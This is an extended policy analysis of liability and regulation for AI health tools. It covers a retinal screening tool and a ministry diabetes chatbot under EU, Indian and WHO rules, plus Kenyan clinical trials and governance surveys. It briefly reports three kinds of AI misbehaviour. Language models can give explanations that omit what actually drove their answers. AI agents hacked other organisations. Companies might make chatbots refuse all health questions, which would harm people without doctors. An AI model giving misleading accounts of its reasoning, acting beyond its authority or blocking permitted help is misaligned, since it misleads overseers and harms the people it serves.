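The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, requires the maker of a defective product to compensate people harmed by the product, even if the maker was not careless. Software counts as a product whether a clinic installs it or uses it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. If the company is outside the EU, patients can also claim against its importer or authorised representative.

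The directive covers products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. A copy of the retinal tool that a clinic bought in 2025 would therefore fall under the old rules, unless a later update changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

The woman has to prove that the tool was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in a form she can understand. The court must presume a defect if:

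- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- she shows that the tool breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm.

A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that the product is likely to be defective, or that the defect is likely to have caused the harm. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council give innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of such complexity. A claimant need not explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

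One presumption, which applies when a product breaches a safety rule, will help patients less for now than lawmakers intended. Missing logs count as a breach if the law requires the product to keep them. But the omnibus delayed the AI Act's duty to build automatic logs into high-risk medical devices until August 2028, so it also delayed this help for patients.

### When a missed case is a defect

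A product is defective if it does not offer the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Nobody can expect a screening tool to find every case, so a missed case does not by itself show that the tool is defective. However, if a product's purpose is to prevent harm, a court must take into account any failure to prevent it. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, which is a good comparison because neither a silent alarm nor a missed diagnosis starts the damage. A printed warning that the tool can miss disease would not be enough to make an otherwise defective tool safe.

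Suppose the tool finds only 70 of every 100 people with the disease in rural clinics, instead of the 90 the company promised. It misses 30, and a properly working tool would still have missed about 10 of them. The chance that the defect caused the woman's missed diagnosis is therefore about two in three. If the tool found 85, it would miss 15, and the chance would be one in three. Under ordinary rules of proof, she would then lose her case, and so would every other patient the tool missed, although the defect had harmed five of the 15. Even two in three might not be enough in the many European countries whose courts require a high degree of probability.

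The directive helps her because a court that finds a defect presumes that it caused any harm typical of such a defect. The company would then have to show that a working tool would also have missed her case, and the arithmetic above would be its best argument.

The company also can't limit its liability to the patient by contract. It remains liable for defects introduced by its own updates, and if the tool is defective, a blurred photograph doesn't reduce what it owes her. A court may reduce her compensation if she was careless herself, for example by ignoring failing sight, but the company would have a weak case for this if its tool had told her to come back next year. She has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable. Her right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

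The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so people the tool refers unnecessarily can't use it to recover their bus fares. It also excludes free software that isn't supplied commercially. A ministry that downloads a free model and builds its own retinal tool could become the manufacturer, since the directive also covers products made for publicly funded services. A ministry that substantially modifies the company's tool without the company's consent could also become the manufacturer.

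EU liability rules do little for patients outside the EU. A patient in Kenya harmed by a German company's AI tool can sue the company in Germany, but the court would normally apply Kenyan law if the company sold the tool in Kenya.

### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

If the clinic or the ministry is at fault, the woman has to rely on national law, which usually requires her to prove negligence. Some countries make compensation easier to get. French courts, for example, hold public hospitals liable without fault for harm caused by defective equipment they use, and the EU's Court of Justice accepted that rule in 2011.

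In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made fault-based claims easier across the EU. According to the European Parliament's page on the proposal, *AI liability directive*, courts could have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the harm, unless the defendant rebutted this, and could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Parliament had gone further in 2020, calling for liability without fault for operators of high-risk AI, which could have included hospitals and health ministries.

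The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its AI liability proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". This came shortly after the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor. In May, one parliamentary committee called it premature and unnecessary. Some lawmakers and member states tried to save it, according to *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (Kroet, 2025), but the withdrawal became official in October 2025.

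A year later, the argument revived because AI agents had hacked other organisations. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in which Socialists and Greens demanded new liability rules. The Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had also called the Act sufficient for the risks of AI agents.

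The AI Act lets authorities fine a company, but it gives an injured patient neither a share of the fine nor a right to compensation. Opponents of a new liability law have a stronger argument in the Product Liability Directive, which covers most claims against developers. That directive doesn't cover a ministry that ignored a tool's instructions or kept using the tool after learning that it had failed, and the withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have helped most in those cases.

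### Liability in India

In SAHI, the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare names four parties that might be liable: the developer, the deployer, the application service provider that runs the software, and the user. The ministry wants liability decided case by case on technical and clinical grounds, and in Recommendation 2 it calls for measures to establish who is accountable. This would be fair to the four parties, but it doesn't help the woman prove her case, and she has to work out which of them to sue.

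The ministry also wants to base liability on compliance with standards of safety, security and transparency, many of which do not exist yet. SAHI's wording could mean that breaking a standard counts as evidence of fault, which would help patients, much as the European presumption does. It could also mean that meeting the standards protects a company from claims, which would harm patients because a tool can pass every test and still fail in a rural clinic. A state should therefore treat compliance only as a way to establish fault, not as a defence.

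ICMR's guidelines divide liability more simply. As Joshi and colleagues summarise them, developers and manufacturers may be responsible for harm from flaws in the algorithm, while health workers and institutions are responsible for how they deploy and use it. This division is sensible but hard to apply to the woman's case, because the failure involves both a poor photograph from a cheap camera and a model that can't handle it. The guidelines also give her no enforceable rights.

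Patients therefore depend on older law. Under the Consumer Protection Act of 2019, a person harmed by a product can claim compensation for a defective design or inadequate warnings without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. District commissions hear these complaints and charge nothing for small claims. But the Act defines a product as something in a "gaseous, liquid, or solid state", which fits software badly, especially software that runs on a remote server. The woman may also struggle to show that she is a consumer, because the state bought the tool and screened her free of charge.

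The same problem affects complaints about care. The Supreme Court decided in 1995 that consumer law covers medical services, but not at hospitals that treat everybody for free. A patient who pays a private clinic for the same test can go to the consumer commission, while a patient at a free government clinic has to sue in the ordinary courts. The state is liable in those courts for its staff's negligence, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1996 for a government hospital.

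Negligence is hard to prove in a case like this. Indian courts ask whether a health worker acted as a reasonable body of professionals would have done, and a nurse who used a licensed tool as she was trained to probably did. The woman would have a better case against the state for its own decisions, such as buying unsuitable cameras or skipping the rechecks, if she could get the records. When public bodies help to build the tool as well as use it, as with MadhuNetrAI, she has fewer organisations to choose between when bringing a claim.

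India's device rules require whoever runs a clinical investigation to treat and compensate participants whom it injures. An Indian patient can therefore have a stronger claim while an AI tool is experimental than after it is in wide use.

### Whether doctors who keep control carry the blame

Under every framework, a person should make the medical decision, and courts tend to look first at whoever made it. A company can label its tool as an aid to clinicians and argue that the clinician should have known better. Indian consumer law partly supports this argument, because patients can't claim against a manufacturer for failure to warn if the law allows the product to be used only under expert supervision and the manufacturer properly warned the experts. Critics conclude that requiring human control protects companies more than patients.

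Some experimental evidence supports this worry. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,300 American adults a written case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient sued. When AI had also missed the bleed, 50 per cent sided with the patient. When AI had detected it and the radiologist had disagreed, 73 per cent did. The participants read a short summary, whereas real juries hear experts, but doctors who learn of such results have a reason to follow the software even when they doubt it, which would defeat the purpose of having a doctor involved.

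Defenders of the present rules answer that responsibility makes people careful, which is true of a doctor who has the time and skill to check a result. The argument is much less convincing for a nurse who has never learned to read a retinal photograph, because fear of being sued won't help her interpret one. She might refer everyone to protect herself, leaving the district hospital with 8,000 patients to examine.

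Under the Indian test and similar ones elsewhere, a clinician who reasonably relied on an approved tool will often not be liable. The patient may then get no compensation from anyone, which is a worse flaw than unfairly blaming clinicians. In public clinics the state usually pays any damages, though a nurse can still face a disciplinary hearing or a police complaint.

The best solution is for clinicians to keep the power to overrule a tool while the company and the health service pay for its errors. A clinician would be personally responsible only for things she could have done differently, such as ignoring a patient who reported sudden loss of sight. The Product Liability Directive already partly does this, because the maker of a defective tool owes the patient the same compensation even if someone else's mistake contributed to the harm.

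### The woman's claim under each system

| | A country that adopts WHO's model | An EU country | India, free government clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom she can claim against | Everyone who developed or deployed the tool | The company, or its importer or representative; the clinic under national law | The state in the ordinary courts; the company, if consumer law covers software and her |
| What she must prove | That using the tool led to her loss of sight | Company: defect, harm and the link, with presumptions to help; clinic: usually negligence | State: negligence and the link; company: defect, harm and the link |
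| What the ministry owes | Prompt redress, even without fault, and steps to prevent a repeat | Compensation if it runs the clinic and national law holds it liable | Compensation if it or its staff were negligent |

In all three columns, the patient can lose her claim for lack of evidence. She lost her sight after nine months, but the AI Act will require clinics to keep logs for a minimum of six. By then, the clinic could lawfully have deleted the record of which software version analysed her photograph, unless another law required it to keep that record. A ministry should keep the photograph and the software's records for at least ten years, which costs very little, and give patients a copy when they ask.

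The purchase contract ultimately determines who pays. Software companies often limit their liability to the fees they have received, so a ministry that pays $40,000 a year for the retinal tool might recover no more than that if 20 patients go blind. The ministry should refuse such a limit for injuries to patients, require the company to carry insurance, and insist that its own country's courts can hear disputes. A small ministry may not get all three terms and should put insurance first, because a company with no money cannot pay a judgment.

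The ministry also has to tell patients when its yearly recheck finds that their case was missed. It should call them back at once, explain the mistake and pay for their journey. For someone whose sight can still be saved, that call matters more than any compensation, even though lawyers sometimes advise against admitting errors.

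## Chatbots and general-purpose models

Suppose the ministry also wants a chatbot, so that the 8,000 people with diabetes in the district can ask questions by phone between visits. It would pay a technology company for access to a general-purpose model, add the national diabetes guidelines and offer the service in the local language. Some patients already ask ChatGPT the same questions.

The EU's experts wrote in 2019 and WHO's in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they mostly had tools like the retinal one in mind. Testers can check that tool because each photograph either shows disease that needs treatment or doesn't. A chatbot may get a question about insulin, chest pain, a herbal remedy or a grandson's fever, and testers can only try the questions they think of. If they check 3,000 answers and find none dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could still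 be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, the chatbot would give about 400 dangerous answers a year if each patient asked one question a week.

Test results also go out of date quickly, because companies often replace their models. The same version can also answer a question differently when the wording changes. Patients can use a consumer chatbot without going through a health system. In that case, no ministry has compared the chatbot with the alternatives, no nurse sees its answers, and nobody rechecks a sample of the people it told to stay at home.

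### WHO's advice at each stage

WHO's January 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models divides responsibility among three parties. A developer trains the general model, a second organisation turns it into a health service, and a deployer, such as a ministry or hospital, offers that service to people. WHO calls the second organisation the "provider", but the AI Act uses that word more broadly, so "builder" is less confusing. One organisation can fill all three roles.

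The experts warn that patients who use a chatbot on their own may get false or incomplete answers, be manipulated, lose privacy, have less contact with clinicians, and receive care outside the health system. They also worry that a poor country's health system could come to depend on a model that its owner updates only for rich countries.

| Stage | What WHO asks of companies and deployers | What WHO asks of governments |
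|---|---|---|
| Developing the model | Be open about the training data; assess risks to privacy; involve patients and clinicians; search for faults by attacking the model; pay data workers a living wage | Enforce data protection law; audit models early; describe what health systems need; fund public computing power and data |
| Building a health service | Prove that a service regulated as a medical device performs as advertised | Name an agency to approve health uses; require published impact assessments that outsiders audit; keep unapproved clinical tools inside trials or supervised test schemes |
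| Deploying it | Avoid settings where known biases or errors make it unsuitable; warn people prominently; offer fair prices and local languages | Require independent audits of large services after release, with results by age, race or disability; train health workers; use purchasing power to demand openness |

Some of this advice fits general models badly. As in 2021, the experts want developers to design models for "well-defined tasks", but general models are appealing because they can do tasks nobody defined in advance. The advice makes more sense for the builder, who can limit the ministry's chatbot to diabetes and have it pass other questions to a nurse.

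The experts say a company that doesn't want its model used for health can refuse to license it for that purpose, block medical questions, or warn users clearly and direct them to proper help. If it does none of these, they think it takes on duties that nobody else can fulfil, because it alone decided what data went into the model. They also suggest that consumer law could stop chatbots from using phrases such as "I think", which encourage people to treat software as human.

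They made no recommendation on whether regulators should assess every general-purpose model or only the biggest, partly because strict rules for all might favour the companies that can most easily afford to comply.

### The AI Act's rules for model makers

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Since August 2025 it has required the companies that make them to:

- keep technical documentation that the European Commission can ask to see;
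- tell builders what the model can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Free and open-source models are mostly exempt from the first two duties. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act.

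The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a company to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines up to the same maximum as for high-risk systems.

These duties do little for someone who gets bad medical advice. None sets a standard for the accuracy of health answers, and a systemic risk must involve large-scale harm. Wrongly telling one patient to skip his insulin would not qualify, though a widespread pattern of such answers might, since the Act's definition mentions public health. The documentation for builders is more useful. A ministry outside the EU has no right to it but could make it a condition of purchase.

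Since August 2026, companies have had to tell chatbot users that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. In Daily Baltic's *Patients trust AI health advice but expect doctors to take responsibility* (2026), the Estonian commentator Kristjan Port argues that such a notice may not stop someone in distress from treating the software as if it were alive. He cites survey data in which two-thirds of respondents trusted a chatbot's health advice. The notice is still worth having, but people cannot learn from it how often the advice is wrong.

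The GDPR applies too, because patients reveal health data when they describe their symptoms. In *Patient rights and AI medical chatbots*, Li sees a built-in conflict between a law designed for static, traceable data and systems that keep changing. The ministry can avoid much of this problem by forbidding the company to train on patients' conversations.

### Wellness chatbots and medical devices

Whether a chatbot is a medical device in the EU depends on the purpose its maker declares, as for any other software. The recitals of the Medical Device Regulation exclude general-purpose software, even when used in a hospital, and software for lifestyle and well-being. WHO's experts quote a regulator who takes a similar view of general models whose developers make no medical claims. But the experts also expect chatbots that give medical advice to count as devices under both EU and US rules. A consumer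 chatbot can belong to both groups, because its maker disclaims any medical purpose while millions of people use it for medical advice.

ChatGPT now has a space where people can share their medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it initially excluded users in the EU, Switzerland and the UK. It said that the service would support medical care without replacing it and was not for diagnosis or treatment, which helps to keep the service outside medical device law. Yet someone who uploads blood test results and asks what they mean probably wants something close to a diagnosis.

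The disclaimer matters more because people do not use the answers well. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use. Tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35 per cent, no better than the control group. Some left out important details, and others overlooked a correct suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But Gesund.at's *ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that the first independent safety analysis of ChatGPT Health also found it sometimes unreliable in recognising emergencies and responding to suicidal thoughts.

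Chatbot makers that do claim a medical purpose can get approval. In 2025 Prof. Valmed, a German service that uses a language model to answer doctors' questions, received European certification in class IIb, which is probably also the retinal tool's class. Elsewhere the rules are unsettled. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration asked how it should regulate generative AI in medical devices and received hundreds of comments from patients, health care providers and companies. Britain's commission on health AI published its proposals in September in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

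WHO also draws this line for its own use of AI. Its list of permitted uses (WHO, 2026) allows virtual assistants such as S.A.R.A.H. to give health information to the public, but forbids the use of AI for medical advice that no health professional has checked. Under this rule, the ministry's chatbot may explain what diabetic eye disease is but may not tell a woman with sudden blurred vision that she can wait. The rule is harder to apply to questions in between, such as how long blurred vision usually lasts, because a patient will treat the answer as advice.

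WHO's 2024 guidance calls the space between clinical and wellness products a "grey zone" and recommends that governments set common standards for it and ban products that don't meet them. The main objection is that companies might respond by blocking all health questions, which would most hurt people who have no doctor. Regulators could avoid some of that harm with a narrower rule that leaves general conversation alone but treats a product as medical once it invites people to share their records and interprets them, regardless of any disclaimer.

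### What India's texts omit

India's texts barely mention chatbots. In SAHI, the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare notes that start-ups use AI to assess symptoms and provide virtual care. It also expects "agentic" AI, which takes actions towards a goal with little supervision, to help forecast demand and manage supplies. None of the 32 recommendations is specifically about chatbots or general-purpose models. The ministry judges risk partly by autonomy and scale, and a popular health chatbot would rank near the top on both. But the risk classification covers AI "deployed in healthcare", so it may not apply to an app that people use at home.

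ICMR published its guidelines four months after ChatGPT's release, and Joshi and colleagues describe them as promoting a human in the loop. A patient using a chatbot alone on her phone has no clinician in the loop. She can exercise her right to refuse AI by closing the app, but that doesn't protect her if the clinic has replaced its telephone line with the chatbot.

The India AI Governance Guidelines of 2025 leave most risks to existing law. They recommend that the government clarify how the Information Technology Act applies to AI companies, since Parliament wrote its rules on online intermediaries for services that carry other people's content. They also propose a national database of AI incidents, which could help to reveal dangerous health advice. But they create no equivalent of the EU duty to give information about a model to developers who build on it.

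India's telemedicine guidelines ban AI that counsels patients or prescribes, which is the closest thing the country has to a rule on medical chatbots. The ban would constrain a chatbot on the supervised eSanjeevani service but probably not a general one that a foreign company offers directly to the public.

### AI Consult in Kenya

The best evidence from a poorer country is about a tool for clinicians rather than patients. Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during the visit, but the clinician still makes every decision. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a serious concern that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on.

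Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics where some clinicians had an AI decision-support tool and others did not. Independent doctors who rated the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, or about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. Clinicians also improved with practice, and the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent. But the doctors rated written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes would improve the ratings even if care stayed the same. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI employees were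 among the co-authors.

In a later trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

| Result | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
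| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |

After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) described this as a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had slightly more of them. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

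The notes were again better, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 per cent safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only 195 of the 1,000 and ignored 232. The panel, which worked from the records, thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. In this trial, clinicians who kept control often disregarded sound advice, the opposite of the automation bias that the frameworks warn about. Clinicians without the tool were slightly more likely to identify people at risk of type 2 diabetes, though with so many outcomes compared, that too could be chance.

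The model cost only four cents per patient, so even a small benefit could be worthwhile. According to NPR, one of the researchers estimated that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. eSanjeevani handles that many consultations in about half a day. Following up so many patients would be expensive, but few health systems are better placed to find out whether the model helps.

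Penda's history also supports WHO's advice to compare AI with older methods. In 2019 and 2020 it added simple decision trees for some common conditions to its record system, along with other improvements. Within a year, clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40 per cent to over 90 per cent. The trees covered too few illnesses to replace AI Consult, but a ministry with paper guidelines and a small budget might do well to start with them. In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) tried an approach between the two, using a language model in two public facilities in Kenya only for newborn care under the national protocols.

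### Old duties and a new service

Many duties in the 2019 and 2021 texts apply to the ministry's chatbot as they stand, but three need rewriting.

| Duty | For a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Compare AI with other solutions (WHO) | Unchanged |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI (EU and WHO) | Unchanged |
| Protect privacy (both) | Unchanged, though people may tell a chatbot more than a clinic's form asks for |
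| Serve people of different languages and abilities (both) | Unchanged |
| Prove performance in trials before use (WHO) | Test each task, and test again when the model changes |
| Keep people in control (both) | Limit what the chatbot may advise, and pass urgent cases to a person |
| Explain results (both) | Show the guideline behind each answer |

OpenAI had released several stronger models before Korom and colleagues published their study of GPT-4o. A ministry could therefore run one trial of the whole service and then test each new version on a fixed set of local questions. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) used this kind of test in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, which compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases. Explanations need a new rule because a chatbot can give a convincing reason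 that played no part in its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that language models' accounts of their reasoning can omit what influenced their answers, and a nurse can't check such an account as she would a guideline.

Responsibility depends on how the ministry sets up the service. In the EU, a ministry that has a chatbot built and offers it under its own name would probably be its provider under the AI Act. If the chatbot has a medical purpose, the ministry would also be the manufacturer under device law and might need a notified body. Adding guidelines would not make the ministry the maker of the underlying model, because the Commission expects that to happen only when the changes use about a third as much computing power as the original training. The technology company keeps its duties for the model. If the ministry buys a finished chatbot from a specialist firm, the firm is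 the provider and the ministry is the deployer, which is safer for a ministry with few engineers.

Under WHO's 2024 guidance, the ministry would be accountable if it used the model despite receiving a clear warning that it was unsuitable for the setting. SAHI's four liable parties fit this chain well because they include the firm that runs the application. The ministry still has to divide liability in its contracts, with the same terms on updates as for the retinal tool.

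The ministry also needs people to take over from the chatbot. If 8,000 patients each ask one question a week and one question in a hundred is urgent, a nurse would get about 11 urgent calls a day, some at night. A warning to contact the clinic does little for a patient who is losing her sight if nobody answers.

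## What health ministries have put into practice

The hypothetical ministry with the retinal tool and the chatbot now needs an impact assessment, local test results, a yearly recheck of patients sent home, a long contract and a nurse on call at night. Few real governments have nearly all of these. The best evidence comes from a survey by WHO's regional office for Europe, which has 53 member states, from Iceland to Kyrgyzstan.

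### The survey of the European region

*Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region* (Adib, Letchford and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by the WHO regional office. The office sent 60 questions, in English and Russian, to every government in the region, and fifty replied. Each government named a coordinator, who collected answers from national experts between June 2024 and March 2025, and WHO staff checked the answers against documents.

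WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025) reports that 32 of the 50 countries use AI in diagnosis, but only four have a national strategy for AI in health and seven more are writing one. In *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible*, WHO/Europe's regional director, Kluge (2026), called this gap between use and governance the "defining challenge" of AI in health.

The contrast is weaker than it seems. *Leveraging artificial intelligence for better health in Europe*, a set of slides by Novillo Ortiz, who heads the regional office's AI work, divides the 32 countries into 15 with established use, 14 with pilots and three with informal use. Informal use can mean a few clinics (Dell'Anna and Yilmaz, 2025, *AI integration in healthcare*). In addition, 33 countries have an AI strategy for the whole economy, and EU device law protects patients whether or not their health ministry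 has published a strategy.

| What the government has | Countries, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| An agency that assesses and approves AI for health | 27 |
| An agency that monitors its use | 12 |
| Ethics guidelines on AI, for health or for all sectors | 14 |
| AI training for working doctors | 12 |
| AI training for working nurses | 8 |
| A policy on how people can complain about AI | 5 |
| Liability standards for AI, or guidance on applying existing ones | 4 |

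Governments have done the most on approving AI tools, which resembles the product approval they already did, and much less on what happens after a clinic buys one. All the frameworks rely on people to catch a tool's mistakes, but only eight governments train nurses to do this, and only two train community health workers.

Of the 14 governments with ethics guidelines, 13 reported that theirs cover human well-being, safety and the public interest, which is almost the wording of WHO's second principle. The similarity comes partly from the survey, whose questions WHO and EU staff had reviewed to match WHO's guidance, so it is not clear evidence that WHO influenced the guidelines.

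The answers also depend on how each coordinator understood the terms. In answer to one question, ten governments reported new laws specifically on health AI, but in answer to another, only four reported specific legislation to govern it. Officials have reasons to present their government well, so the low figures are probably not underestimates. WHO has a reason to find that countries need more guidance. The European Commission funded the edition of the report on EU countries, according to UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*.

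### Africa, Asia and the Americas

Nobody seems to have published a count for another region that can be set beside the European one. The African figures measure other things:

- Of the 47 countries in WHO's African Region, 38 report a digital health strategy, which covers matters such as electronic records and text messages. Abdi, Abdullahi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa*, add that only nine of the 34 public ones were rated strong.
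- Four of Africa's 54 countries had a formal AI strategy in 2022, according to the review *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare*. Another review, *Data science and artificial intelligence for maternal, newborn and child health*, names seven: Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius, Rwanda, Senegal and Tunisia. These strategies cover the whole economy.
- No country in Southern Africa had a dedicated framework for AI in health, according to the Science for Africa Foundation's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Global Health in Africa* (2025), which rests mainly on a survey and meetings from 2023.

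The Science for Africa Foundation also found that more than half of its Southern African respondents didn't know of their own country's AI policies and laws. Most respondents worked in research or policy, so nurses are even less likely to have heard of these texts.

The AI strategy that Mauritius adopted in 2018, with health among its priorities, runs counter to WHO's advice. It advertises an eight-year tax exemption for innovative companies but sets out no explicit ethical principles, and it suggests that market players define "the parameters of their own liabilities". Under that approach, a woman whose eye disease an AI tool missed would depend on terms that the company and the ministry had agreed without her.

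In *Mapping National Governance of AI for Health*, Wang, George and colleagues (2026), from Peking University and WHO, have found 149 relevant sources and will grade national policies worldwide on 25 principles. A policy gets the top grade on a principle only if it gives working details, such as which institution is responsible or how enforcement works. This is a much better test than whether a strategy exists. Their search ended in April 2025, so they will not cover SAHI, which would probably get the second grade, "partially addressed", on many of the 25 principles.

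### What the guidelines take for granted

Governments that do write guidelines tend to start from the same assumptions. *AI Through Ethical Lenses* (Arbelaez Ossa, Milford and colleagues, 2024) examined eight guidelines for AI in health care using discourse analysis, which studies how a text makes some ideas seem obvious. WHO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued two of them. The others came from Britain, the United States, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all high-income countries. The researchers found none from Africa, Latin America or Central Asia that met their criteria.

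They identified three assumptions, including that AI is coming and will be useful, so the only task left is to manage its risks. Drug regulators, by contrast, expect a company to show a medicine's benefit before they discuss how to use it. Another assumption is that principles are the right way to guide AI, although most of the texts don't specify what meeting those principles would require. One British document tells manufacturers to compare their product with existing benchmarks but doesn't specify what score is good enough.

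The third assumption, found in several guidelines, is that the public's lack of trust is an obstacle to adoption. They give less attention to whether the tools are trustworthy. Guidelines treat patients mostly as people to protect and inform, and none was written for or with patients.

Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues credit WHO with asking whether to use AI at all, and with recognising that cheaper solutions without technology can work just as well. They report that only Singapore's guidelines give patients a choice between AI and a clinician, which is a little hard on WHO, whose experts also wanted people to be able to refuse AI without losing essential care. The study is one team's reading of eight English-language texts, and its search ended in 2022.

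India's later texts offer a rough check on whether only rich countries make these assumptions. ICMR's 2023 guidelines depart from the pattern by giving patients a right to refuse. SAHI largely follows the pattern, since its first sutra is about trust and another puts innovation ahead of restraint. A poorer country can evidently be just as optimistic, and it has more reason to be because it has fewer doctors.

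### Global rules or local discretion

Seventeen months before WHO published its guidance, Bærøe, Miyata-Sturm and Henden argued in *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health* (2020) that the EU guidelines could not work worldwide because they left too much to local judgement. The EU group expected people to settle conflicts between principles through open democratic debate, but many countries have no institutions able to hold that debate and control the result.

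They also argue that a poor country's judgement might go wrong even with honest officials. Pressure to meet the UN's health targets and the industry's interest in sales both favour adoption. People accept more risk where existing care is worse, so applying the same principles everywhere can mean approving lower standards for the poor. A ministry in a poorer country may consider a tool merely because it exists, even if no rich country would license it. And as AI replaces health workers, fewer people can draw on experience to tell politicians what patients need.

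Bærøe and colleagues want explicit rules that don't vary with context, at least until countries have built their own institutions. They propose that rich countries compensate poorer ones for the tools they give up, for example by paying to train health workers, and that WHO lead the effort.

The case for local discretion is strong too. Joshi and colleagues discuss calls for a "situated ethics" in India, because individual consent, as European law understands it, may fit badly where literacy is low and communities make many health decisions together. A fixed rule can also do harm. If a global rule required a specialist to confirm every result from the retinal tool, the rural district could screen only the 3,000 people whose photographs the city hospital has offered to read, leaving the other 5,000 unscreened.

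But the person who exercises local discretion is usually an official, often the one who announced the project, and the farmer who has to travel for a wrong referral has no part in it. Bærøe and colleagues are right about that, and the answer is probably to settle some questions globally and leave others open. Every ministry should need results from patients like its own, broken down by group, and a working way to switch the tool off, as PAHO's AI-GUARD already requires on paper. Districts can differ on how many unnecessary referrals to accept for each case found, and on who asks for consent and how.

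Enforcement is the harder problem for their proposal, since a country that can't hold a public debate about AI may not be able to enforce a global rule either. WHO gets around this for vaccines, medicines and certain diagnostic tests by checking their quality itself. UN agencies buy from its list, so a manufacturer has to satisfy WHO even if the buyer's own regulator is weak. Extending that system to AI diagnostics would give WHO's standards far more force than another set of principles would.

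### SAHI after its launch

SAHI's 32 recommendations have no dates or named owners, and they don't appear to have funding. Most would need all three. The table lists five that others depend on, and its middle column gives the body whose existing role best fits each one.

| Recommendation | Who could own it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1: classify tools by risk | CDSCO for medical devices; nobody for other software | Tiers, and duties for each |
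| 7: monitor tools after launch | The state that uses the tool | Who can order a stop |
| 19: AI units in health departments | State governments | Staff, money and a date |
| 23: ethics committees able to review AI | ICMR | The framework itself |
| 26: standards for validation | The National Health Authority | Pass marks |

The most visible progress since the launch has been on testing, where the National Health Authority and IIT Kanpur were already building BODH, though BODH was still unfinished in May 2026. Much as in Europe, work advances where an agency already has the responsibility and the staff for it.

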